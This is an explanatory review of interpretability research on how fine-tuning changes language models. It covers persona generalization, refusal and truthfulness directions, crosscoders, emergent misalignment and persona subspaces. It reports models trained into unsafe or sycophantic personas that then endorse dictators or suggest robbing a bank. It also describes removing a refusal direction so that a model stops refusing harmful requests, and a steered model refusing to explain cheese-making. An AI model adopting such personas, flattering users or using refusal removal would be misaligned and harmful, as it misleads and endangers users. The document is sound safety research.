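Choosing which layers to train can also affect where else a behaviour appears. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studied this by using SFT to give five instruction-tuned models an unsafe or sycophantic persona. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families.

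The training data for the unsafe persona was bad advice about either medicine or extreme sports. The tests covered both topics, plus cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social life. One training answer was that a beginner skateboarder should start with stairs and skip the protective gear. For sycophancy, the training data was legal or medical conversations, and the tests covered both topics plus finance, security and sport. Another language model judged whether each response showed the trait, and the trait rate is the share of responses that did.

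Trait rates inside and outside the training domain followed a simple relation once Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues had transformed them with the probit function. This function, written Φ<sup>−1</sup>, converts a rate into a position on a standard normal distribution. A rate of 50% becomes 0, a rate of 84% becomes about 1, and a rate of 16% becomes about −1. The relation is:

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>out</sub>) ≈ α + β Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>in</sub>)

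In the paper's probit-linear relation, *p*<sub>in</sub> is the trait rate in the training domain and *p*<sub>out</sub> is the rate in another domain. The intercept α sets *p*<sub>out</sub> when *p*<sub>in</sub> is 50%, and the slope β sets how quickly *p*<sub>out</sub> rises as the model learns the trait more strongly.

When all the layers were trainable, all five models shared roughly one line for each pair of domains. To test whether the line could predict a new model, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas. Some errors were much larger, especially for the unsafe persona, where the line was less accurate than the new model's average in 7 of 50 tests.

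Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so the trait spread less only because the model had also learned it less well. LoRA and weight decay, which penalises large weights, also had little effect on the line's slope, and neither changed it by more than 0.13 in Qwen2.5-14B.

Restricting the training to three consecutive layers made a larger difference. For the unsafe persona, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten domain pairs. From medical advice to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope for the last three layers was also lower than for the full model in every pair, by a median of 0.28.

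The following example uses those two slopes and, for illustration, an invented intercept of −0.5 for both lines. The real lines have their own intercepts.

| Trait rate in the training domain | Rate outside, first three layers trained (slope 0.63) | Rate outside, last three layers trained (slope 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 97.5% | 77% | 59% |

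An in-domain rate of 84% converts to about 1. With the first three layers trained, the position outside the domain is 0.63 − 0.5 = 0.13, or about 55%. With the last three trained, it is 0.37 − 0.5 = −0.13, or about 45%. The order reverses when the in-domain rate is below 50%, so a lower slope doesn't by itself mean that less of the behaviour spreads.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues therefore also compared the observed rates of unsafe behaviour directly. They paired runs that trained the first three layers of a model with runs that trained its last three and reached nearly the same rate in the training domain. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers gave a lower rate outside that domain 63.2% of the time, with a median difference of only 1.95 percentage points. The benefit was much larger when both runs had learned the unsafe behaviour well. Where both had reached at least 50% in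 the training domain, training the last layers gave a lower rate outside it 94.4% of the time, and the median difference was 28 points. About three-quarters of the matched pairs came from Qwen2.5-14B, so the evidence for the other models is more limited.

The rates also depend heavily on what counts as unsafe. In a large set of medical and home-repair answers, 25.4% were unsafe under the main judging instructions and 4.3% under stricter criteria from earlier research on emergent misalignment. Training the first layers gave the steeper slope under both, so the effect of depth doesn't seem to come from the choice of criteria.

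Depth made little difference for sycophancy. The rate outside the domain was about the same as the rate inside, whether the first or last three layers were trainable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The form of the prompts may be part of the reason. In the published examples, a user introduces himself and states a mistaken belief, and the model agrees enthusiastically. If the other domains use the same form, a model could learn to respond to that form whatever the subject.

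The effect of depth extends beyond harmful personas. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Training later layers again gave lower slopes. Unsafe advice was therefore more like a reading skill than like sycophancy, and the label "persona" did not predict how depth would matter. Training only the last layers to keep an unwanted trait from spreading may also limit how well useful skills transfer.

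### Where steering works best

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues got a third result by steering. They took a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice and, at each layer, subtracted its average activation on safe answers from its average on unsafe ones. They then added the resulting direction to the original model's activations, one layer at a time and at several strengths. Steering at a middle layer produced unsafe responses most often, on both medical and other questions, while steering at early or late layers often produced very few. There was no consistent trend with depth in how far the behaviour spread beyond medical questions.

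Training the last three layers of the same model could teach it to give unsafe medical advice, although steering those layers had little effect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that steering adds the same vector at every token of every input, while training can make a layer respond differently to different inputs. The last layers could then learn to give bad answers to medical questions without containing any single direction that makes the model unsafe in general. Persona directions in the middle layers may be easier to steer because many later layers can still act on them.

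Fine-tuning may also move the best layer for steering. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that the layer where researchers find the refusal direction can change. In one experiment on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data, the researchers built the original model's direction into the weights of the layer identified in the fine-tuned model. An automated jailbreak attack then scored 4, down from 31. The original direction still worked, but anyone reusing one after fine-tuning should check the layer again.

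## What happens inside the model to knowledge, truthfulness and refusal

Researchers can successfully steer a model along a direction without knowing whether post-training created that direction or the base model already had it, so they compare the activations of the base and post-trained models. So far, post-training seems to leave representations of facts and truth mostly unchanged, but it often changes the representation of refusal considerably.

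### Finding a direction and testing it

To estimate a direction, researchers subtract the average activation over one set of texts from the average over another, using a single layer and token position:

*t* = (average over true statements) − (average over false statements)

If the two sets are otherwise alike, differences unrelated to truth should mostly cancel out.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The direction would be (2, 0). Adding it to a false statement's activation moves that activation to where true statements usually lie. To remove a direction from an activation *h*, researchers subtract the part of *h* that lies along it, with *r* as the direction scaled to length one:

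*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* − *r*(*r*<sup>T</sup>*h*)

In the example, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1).

Patching tests individual activations instead of averages. Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked the model to label each one TRUE or FALSE. The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the true statement and save its activations.
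2. Run it on the false statement, but at one layer and one token, replace the activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the answer moves towards TRUE, using ln [*P*(TRUE) / *P*(FALSE)].

Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the relevant information matters. Researchers can also save an activation from one model and insert it into another. If the answer still changes as expected, the second model can use the first one's representation.

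### Facts and truthfulness

For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base and post-trained models had correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets, whose topics included cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary. In both models, the information mattered most at the subject, the object and the last token. The correlations were about as high for a version of the same base model trained only with SFT and for most of the Mistral 7B models tested.

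Some locations can still change despite these correlations. Du and colleagues scaled each map from 0 to 1 and set values below 0.5 to zero. The largest difference at any single location was then between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the dataset.

The representations of facts had also changed somewhat. Patching activations from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the opposite direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones.

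Post-training changed the truthfulness direction only slightly. A classifier built from the base model's direction labelled the post-trained Llama's activations with 81–99% accuracy across six datasets. It was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than a classifier built from the post-trained model's own direction, and it was more accurate on three datasets.

The base model's direction was also just as good for steering. Du and colleagues measured *D* = *P*(TRUE) − *P*(FALSE) before and after adding the direction to false statements, and calculated the share of the largest possible shift that it achieved:

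effect = (*D*<sub>after</sub> − *D*<sub>before</sub>) / (1 − *D*<sub>before</sub>)

For example, if *D* rises from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8, or 0.8. They also steered true statements towards FALSE and measured the effect the same way. In the post-trained Llama, effects ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction and from 0.62 to 0.88 with the post-trained model's own direction.

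These tests used short statements and one-word answers. They show that the model represents whether a statement is true in much the same way before and after post-training, but not that its own answers are equally truthful.

A behaviour can also change without an obvious change in the component researchers suspect. Post-trained models often differ from base models in their confidence, so Du and colleagues examined ten neurons in each model's last layer that adjust confidence without changing which token ranks first. Each base model and its post-trained version shared eight to ten of these neurons, so the neurons don't seem to explain the difference in confidence.

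### Refusal changes more

Du and colleagues estimated refusal directions from 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones, choosing the layer and token position that worked best in each model. The base Llama's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of its post-trained versions. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests when the researchers removed a refusal direction, and harmless requests when they added one.

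| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT only | No steering | 99% | 1% |
| SFT only | SFT only | 79% | 100% |
| SFT only | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Fully post-trained | No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Fully post-trained | Fully post-trained | 1% | 100% |
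| Fully post-trained | SFT only | 36% | 98% |
| Fully post-trained | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had little effect in the fully post-trained model. The results for the SFT model are harder to interpret. Adding the base direction made it refuse more harmless requests than the base model did, but removing even its own direction left most refusals in place. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be more inclined to refuse.

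Different developers trained the SFT model and the fully post-trained model separately from the same base model, yet the SFT model's refusal direction worked fairly well in the other model. This suggests that different post-training runs can produce similar refusal directions.

Results from other model families are mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the base model's refusal direction from the post-trained model reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while removing the post-trained model's own direction ended them. In a small Qwen model, removing the base direction reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the model's own direction. Du and colleagues count both models as cases of poor transfer, but in Qwen the base direction transferred poorly only when it was added. Adding it made the model refuse 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for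 the model's own direction.

The refusal comparison is also less closely matched than the truthfulness one. The base Llama used a plain user-and-assistant format, while the post-trained models used their own chat formats, and the refusal directions came from different token positions. Both differences could lower the cosine similarity. But they probably aren't the full explanation, because in Gemma the layer and position were the same and the formats were similar, and the base direction still mostly failed.

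The direction computed from a base model that refuses only 21% of harmful requests may also be of a different kind. It is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, so it might mostly represent that a request is harmful and contain little about a decision to refuse.

Du and colleagues tested only whether refusal directions from base models work in post-trained models. For the reverse, they cite *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024), which found that refusal directions from post-trained models work in base models. If so, the later layers of a base model can already turn such a direction into a refusal, and post-training may mainly need to make harmful requests activate it.

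### Is refusal a thin change?

The refusal direction changed more than the truthfulness direction did, even though safety training mainly affects the first few output tokens. These results are compatible because a new internal direction can have most of its effect as the response begins.

The change still looks narrow by another measure. Removing one direction from the activations of the fully post-trained Llama lowered its refusal rate from 98% to 1%, so its refusals depended heavily on that direction.

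The evidence does not yet show that safety training changes representations more than capability training does. Facts and judgments of truth, like the trivia that Orgad and colleagues tested, come largely from pretraining. Du and colleagues did not test mathematics or a trained persona, both of which post-training is supposed to change.

### Features shared by two models

Researchers can find a direction by subtraction only if they already know which property to look for. A crosscoder searches more broadly. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but learns one set of features for two models together. For each token, it computes a strength *f*<sub>*j*</sub> for every feature, nearly all of them zero, and uses the same strengths to reconstruct both models' activations. Leaving out a constant term for each model:

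base activation ≈ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub>

chat activation ≈ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub> *c*<sub>*j*</sub>

Each feature has one vector in the base model and another in the chat model. If a feature exists only in the chat model, its base vector should shrink to almost zero. Researchers therefore called a feature "chat-only" if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector.

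This rule proved unreliable. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a standard crosscoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It learned 73,728 features, of which 3,176 looked chat-only. For each of these, they estimated the ratio of its strength in the base model's activations to its strength in the chat model's, where 0 means absent from the base model and 1 means equally present in both. The ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 of them, or 67%, so these features were not really new.

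The cause was the penalty that standard crosscoders use to keep most features inactive:

penalty = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub> (‖*b*<sub>*j*</sub>‖ + ‖*c*<sub>*j*</sub>‖)

If a feature is weaker in the base model, setting its base vector to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The feature then looks chat-only even though the base model has it too.

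The penalty also allows one shared feature to split in two. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 and vectors of length 1 in both models, so its penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the crosscoder instead learns one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, the total is (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty does not favour the correct single-feature description.

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features per token, here to 100. A split feature takes up two of those places, so training favors keeping it whole. With this method, only 134 features looked chat-only, and just one of them had a ratio above 0.6.

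BatchTopK also found more of the real differences. Minder and colleagues found that 301 of its 3,176 most chat-specific features had a ratio below 0.2, compared with only 13 of the same number from the standard method. They found similar problems with the standard method in two Llama models.

### Which new features remained

Several of the remaining features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to stereotypes, and a third activates after the model has refused. Others respond to questions about the model's own experiences, false statements by the user, missing information, jokes, or requests for a summary. Another marks the limits of the model's knowledge, activating when a user asks for the current price of gold but not when the user asks what determines that price.

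To test whether two of the refusal features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues strengthened each one while the model processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the feature for harmful instructions strengthened, the model said it could not explain how to make cheese at home, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature strengthened, it began by warning against generalising about groups of people. In both cases, it then went on to talk about cheese.

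The list includes features related to safety, persona and ordinary assistant tasks, so chat training seems to have added more than refusal features. The features also make refusal look more varied than a single direction suggests. Several features could detect different reasons to refuse and then feed into a common direction, but neither study tested this.

About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The model may therefore gather information about a request at these markers before it starts to answer. This would fit the early peak in token-level divergence, and it is another reason for caution in comparing refusal directions across chat formats.

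Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between the models the crosscoder captured. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. All the features together closed 78% of the gap in KL divergence near the start of the answer, but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. A list of new features can therefore miss much of what changes later in an answer.

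In two further comparisons, one after long reinforcement learning on reasoning and the other after medical fine-tuning, BatchTopK found no features unique to the fine-tuned model. The standard method had given counts of 59 and 246 respectively. But both runs began with models that had already been through post-training, whereas the Gemma comparison covered everything between a base model and a finished chat model. The results therefore don't show that reasoning or medical training would add fewer features than safety training from the same starting point.

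Even some of the features that passed the test may be old ones that the chat model now uses in different situations, because a crosscoder can't distinguish these from newly learned features. In the standard crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one labelled base-only and the other chat-only, whose vectors were nearly parallel. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mostly on different texts.

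### Covering an old ability

The idea that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model can already do is older than crosscoders. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of it in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using very small models and artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what each model had learned.

In one experiment, a model learned to count letters in strings. In 99.9% of its counting examples the letter was *a*, and in the rest it was *b*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count *b*s, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model afterwards did well on strings that followed this rule and poorly on others, as if it were still counting *a*s and adding one. If *f*(*x*) is the number of *a*s in a string, the new behaviour is:

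*g*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) + 1

Jain and colleagues call the added step *g* a wrapper, because it changes the output of an old ability without removing the ability. Pruning just 5–15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*s, and a simple classifier could still predict the number of *a*s from the activations.

Further training restored the model's ability to count *a*s in about 3,000 steps. This was a modest advantage over a model that had originally learned to count *b*s, which needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*s. Recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps when *b*s had been common in pretraining, probably because the model could then count *b*s directly, with less interference with its counting of *a*s.

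The old ability sometimes weakened. With the higher of two learning rates and few *b*s in pretraining, the classifier identified the number of *a*s less accurately.

The same paper describes a more realistic test with models that wrote short children's stories. Jain and colleagues trained the models to include plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways to stop. In two cases the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of training on twists again, those two models used them in 56% and 44% of stories, compared with 31% for the model new to twists. After 300 steps, the two models reached 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the new one. The old ability evidently helped the models relearn, although some of the other fine-tuned models had kept using twists very often.

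In these experiments, a wrapper could both suppress an unwanted behaviour and help with a new task, so the account gives no reason to expect safety training to be shallower than capability training. It also fits the large gains in mathematics that Morris and colleagues achieved by training only 13 numbers. But the models in the 2023 experiments were tiny by current standards, and the effects of ordinary fine-tuning at a low learning rate may not be a reliable indication of what long reinforcement learning does.

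### Storing a new fact

A wrapper around an old ability can't supply a fact that the model has never encountered. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied where in the model such facts end up. They fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on text about 1,000 invented films. The text named each film's two leading actors, and they tested the models on completing sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

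Activation patching is not well suited to this question. Suppose researchers copy an activation at the last token from the fine-tuned model into the original, and the original then gives the correct name. The weights at that layer may have retrieved the name, or it may have arrived from an earlier token. Patching can't distinguish these cases because it replaces everything the model had computed up to that point. The maps of factual knowledge by Du and colleagues have the same limitation, because they show where information matters but don't identify the weights that retrieve it.

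Nief and colleagues therefore swapped weights instead of activations. For each token, they could use either the original weights or the fine-tuned ones. For example, they could use the fine-tuned weights for "Brad Pitt" and the original weights for the rest of the sentence. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights on both the actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them only on the other tokens gave accuracy near zero. The model therefore seems to have two ways to retrieve a new fact. It can add the information while it processes the actor's name, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment, or look it up just before it answers, which they call recall. In some cases, one was enough.

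Language models that learn "A starred with B" often can't complete "B starred with". The next experiment used this failure to separate knowledge of the fact from knowledge of the task. Nief and colleagues trained one model on a single order of the names and another on both. When tested on the order it had not seen, the first model could give the right kind of answer but couldn't name the right actor. In Gemma and Llama, the researchers restored most of the missing performance by changing only some of the weights used at the last token, namely the MLP weights in the last quarter of the layers and the matrices that combine the outputs of the attention heads.

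The other attention weights mattered mainly for the task, and could be taken from the model that had not learned the tested fact. So learning how to answer this type of question and learning the answer itself seem to rely on partly different weights, even within one fine-tuning run.

Most of the evidence comes from artificial sentences about films. Nief and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about 20 films released after the model, but each of the two routes was weaker by itself. Recall was weaker in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia models than in Gemma and Llama.

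One of the datasets that Du and colleagues tested used statements from the SFT data, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, but the base model had almost certainly learned most of them already. The stability of these old facts is therefore weak evidence of where a model stores new ones.

Capability fine-tuning can help a model use an existing ability more effectively or store new information in it. A very small update may be enough to improve a model's reasoning, but storing new information takes a larger one. For example, if each of 1,000 films has a co-star drawn at random from 1,000 actors, recording them all takes about 10,000 bits, while an update of thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208.

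A model's original weights can help retrieve facts learned during fine-tuning. In some of the tests, the model recalled a new fact with the fine-tuned weights used only for the actor's name and the original weights used at the last token.

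## How persona training uses character traits the model already represents

Persona training may add very little new information to a model, whereas a model has to store a new fact somewhere. Pretraining text includes the words of villains and patient teachers, and a base model learns to predict what each would write next. If the model already represents their traits, persona training may only have to make some of those traits more active. Most of the evidence for this comes from bad characters that developers did not mean to create.

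### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes endorsed dictators or suggested crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this behaviour disappeared. The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter as well as the code itself.

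The rate depends heavily on the questions. In the original study it was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers fixed in advance, so percentages from different studies are not comparable.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model gave a user who needed money quickly a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers in the same fields didn't cause emergent misalignment. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be the loss of that training.

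Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward carries little information, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This resembles the explanation for why training only 13 numbers can improve a model's mathematics.

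### Persona vectors and persona features

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To get one for evil, they compared a model's activations under a system prompt that told it to be evil with its activations under one that told it to be kind. The difference is a direction, called the evil vector, and researchers can measure how far fine-tuning moves a model along it. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training data written in an evil character moved activations further along this vector than incorrect advice did, and that the trait was stronger after training. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the movement caused the behaviour.

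Wang and colleagues wanted to find the relevant traits without naming them beforehand. They used a sparse autoencoder as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the middle-layer activations that GPT-4o computes for pretraining text. This gave 2.1 million features.
2. Run GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 test prompts, and rank the features by how much more active they became.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of about 1,000 leading features.
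4. Keep the ten that caused the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

The most effective of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, so the change is more varied than a switch to one evil character.

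The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the behavioural tests still found no misalignment, so a model's activations can evidently change before its text does.

The autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, so this method is much better at finding existing features that became stronger than at finding new ones. It can show that fine-tuning uses existing traits, but it can't rule out that fine-tuning also adds new ones.

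In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field would cancel out. In the misaligned models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play were more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were less active.

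Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most almost never had this effect. The size of a feature's change also did not predict how well it worked for steering, so the largest internal change may again not be the cause.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and mocking or cynical opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on this human-written text mostly made the models incoherent. When another model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, models fine-tuned on those gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with little incoherence. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role, and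 that text written as an assistant's answers does this efficiently.

Fine-tuning on human writing can apparently cause broad misalignment too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people had posted online. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The question-and-answer form may therefore matter more than who wrote the text. The effect of the upvoted answers is harder to explain as the model adopting a bad character.

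### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the ordinary helpful character that post-training produces. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. Each role answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. Another model discarded answers that did not fit the role, and the average activation over the rest became that role's vector. The Assistant Axis is then a difference of averages:

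axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

The axis closely matched the direction along which the role vectors varied most. The vectors for consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, while those for bards and ghosts were near the other. Steering towards the assistant made the models more resistant to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character. Steering away made them more willing to claim a human past, and strong steering made two of the models write mystical prose.

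Most of this structure seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on answers written by the post-trained version, and the main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. Using the same answers may make the models look more alike, but a steering experiment also supports the conclusion. The researchers took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base models, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The base models then described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant more often, and a religious purpose less often. Post-training apparently builds the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the model already represents.

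A model can move along the axis without any training. In long simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, all three models drifted away from the assistant persona, while coding conversations kept them close to it. A low position on the axis is therefore weak evidence that someone has fine-tuned a model. It is also an incomplete measure of danger, because the "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon persona was more likely to give harmful answers.

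To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If *v* is the axis scaled to length one, *p* is the activation's position along it and τ is the minimum, then whenever *p* is below τ:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + (τ − *p*)*v*

Capping raises any activation below a set minimum to that minimum, so with a minimum of 5, an activation of 3 becomes 5 and one of 7 stays the same. Capping activations at several middle-to-late layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

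### Finding a persona subspace before the bad training

Features found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might describe the result of the training without having helped to produce it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this problem by identifying the relevant directions before any bad fine-tuning.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote a response under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. The response tokens were identical in both runs, so the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

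Nadaf averaged this difference over the response, repeated the procedure with twelve pairs of descriptions in each of four domains, and kept the four strongest directions for each domain. Each set of four spans a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

To compare two such subspaces, Nadaf used the average squared cosine of the angles between them:

overlap = ¼ (cos²θ<sub>1</sub> + cos²θ<sub>2</sub> + cos²θ<sub>3</sub> + cos²θ<sub>4</sub>)

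The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces of this size would have an overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The average across the domains was 0.513, 657 times as high. Even code, which has little to do with sports advice, shared most of its persona subspace with the other domains.

The ratio is large mainly because random directions hardly overlap in 5,120 dimensions. An overlap of 0.513 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so the subspaces were similar but far from identical. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf extracted the same way, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, perhaps because a formal tone looks much the same in medicine and in code.

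Nadaf therefore tested whether the persona directions were really style directions. The overlap between the shared persona subspace and the shared style subspace was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. About 90% lay outside the topic subspace. Persona and style are still related, because their overlap is more than 100 times what chance would give.

### Blocking the subspace and adding it

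Nadaf next removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout a bad fine-tuning run, so the model had to learn without it. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had no bad fine-tuning. Another language model judged the answers, and only coherent ones could count as misaligned.

| Intervention | Broad misalignment | Control |
|---|---|---|
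| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Rose from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment from a random vector of the same size |
| Remove the subspace from activations after fine-tuning | Fell by about a third | Practically no change with a random subspace removed |
| Block the subspace in the weight gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no block |

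The random controls show that removing or adding just any directions doesn't have these effects. Misalignment also rose from 0.3% to 5.6% to 19.8% as Nadaf increased the amount added, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At larger amounts, the text began to break down.

The persona subspace partly overlaps with the Assistant Axis, so removing the subspace might have worked by disturbing the assistant's normal behaviour. Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out the shared part, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

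Removing the subspace was much less effective after the bad fine-tuning had finished. These directions seem necessary for the model to acquire the broad misalignment, but afterward it may express much of that misalignment without them. The later intervention may also simply have been weaker.

A further experiment only weakly supports the idea that the model infers a bad author. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A step on insecure code raised it slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose, but a step on ordinary chat raised it most. After 375 steps, the judged answers didn't show the expected order either. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

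### Why the weights can take other routes

The first and last rows of the table are compatible, even though the same subspace was essential in the activations and irrelevant in the weight gradient. An activation can point along a direction without any weight update doing so.

Suppose the persona were a single direction *r*. Blocking *r* in the gradient stops the trained matrices from learning to write along *r*. They can still learn to write along another direction, *s*, and if a later layer's weights already turn *s* into *r*, the persona will still appear in the activations. Removing *r* from the activations blocks that route at the layers where *r* is removed. Nadaf did not trace the actual route, so this is only one possible explanation.

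The two blocks also differed in that training could change seven kinds of matrix in the activation experiment but only two in the gradient experiment. Nadaf also did the reverse, keeping only the part of the gradient that lay along the subspace. This still produced 11.5% misalignment, though the model learned the narrow task less well, so updates along the persona directions can contribute to misalignment even though they aren't necessary for it.

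Editing the weights after training had similarly little effect. In one test, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. The component made up only 0.3% of the total change by size, and subtracting it did not selectively reduce the misalignment.

In another experiment, Nadaf edited the matrices that write to the activations so they could no longer write into the persona subspace. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of them lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. Adding them triggered misaligned behaviour at the same dose as in the unedited model. The trait had re-formed without further training, presumably because the remaining weights could still produce it.

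Other weight edits might still work where these failed. All of Nadaf's edits used the same rough translation of the activation subspace into weights, which had little relation to the weight directions where the misaligned models' updates were concentrated. Blocking those update directions during training lowered a probability-based measure of misalignment somewhat more than a random restriction did, but the share of misaligned answers only fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nadaf didn't try editing those directions after training. Orgad and colleagues did reduce emergent misalignment by pruning a sparse set of weights before fine-tuning, so intervening on weights can help.

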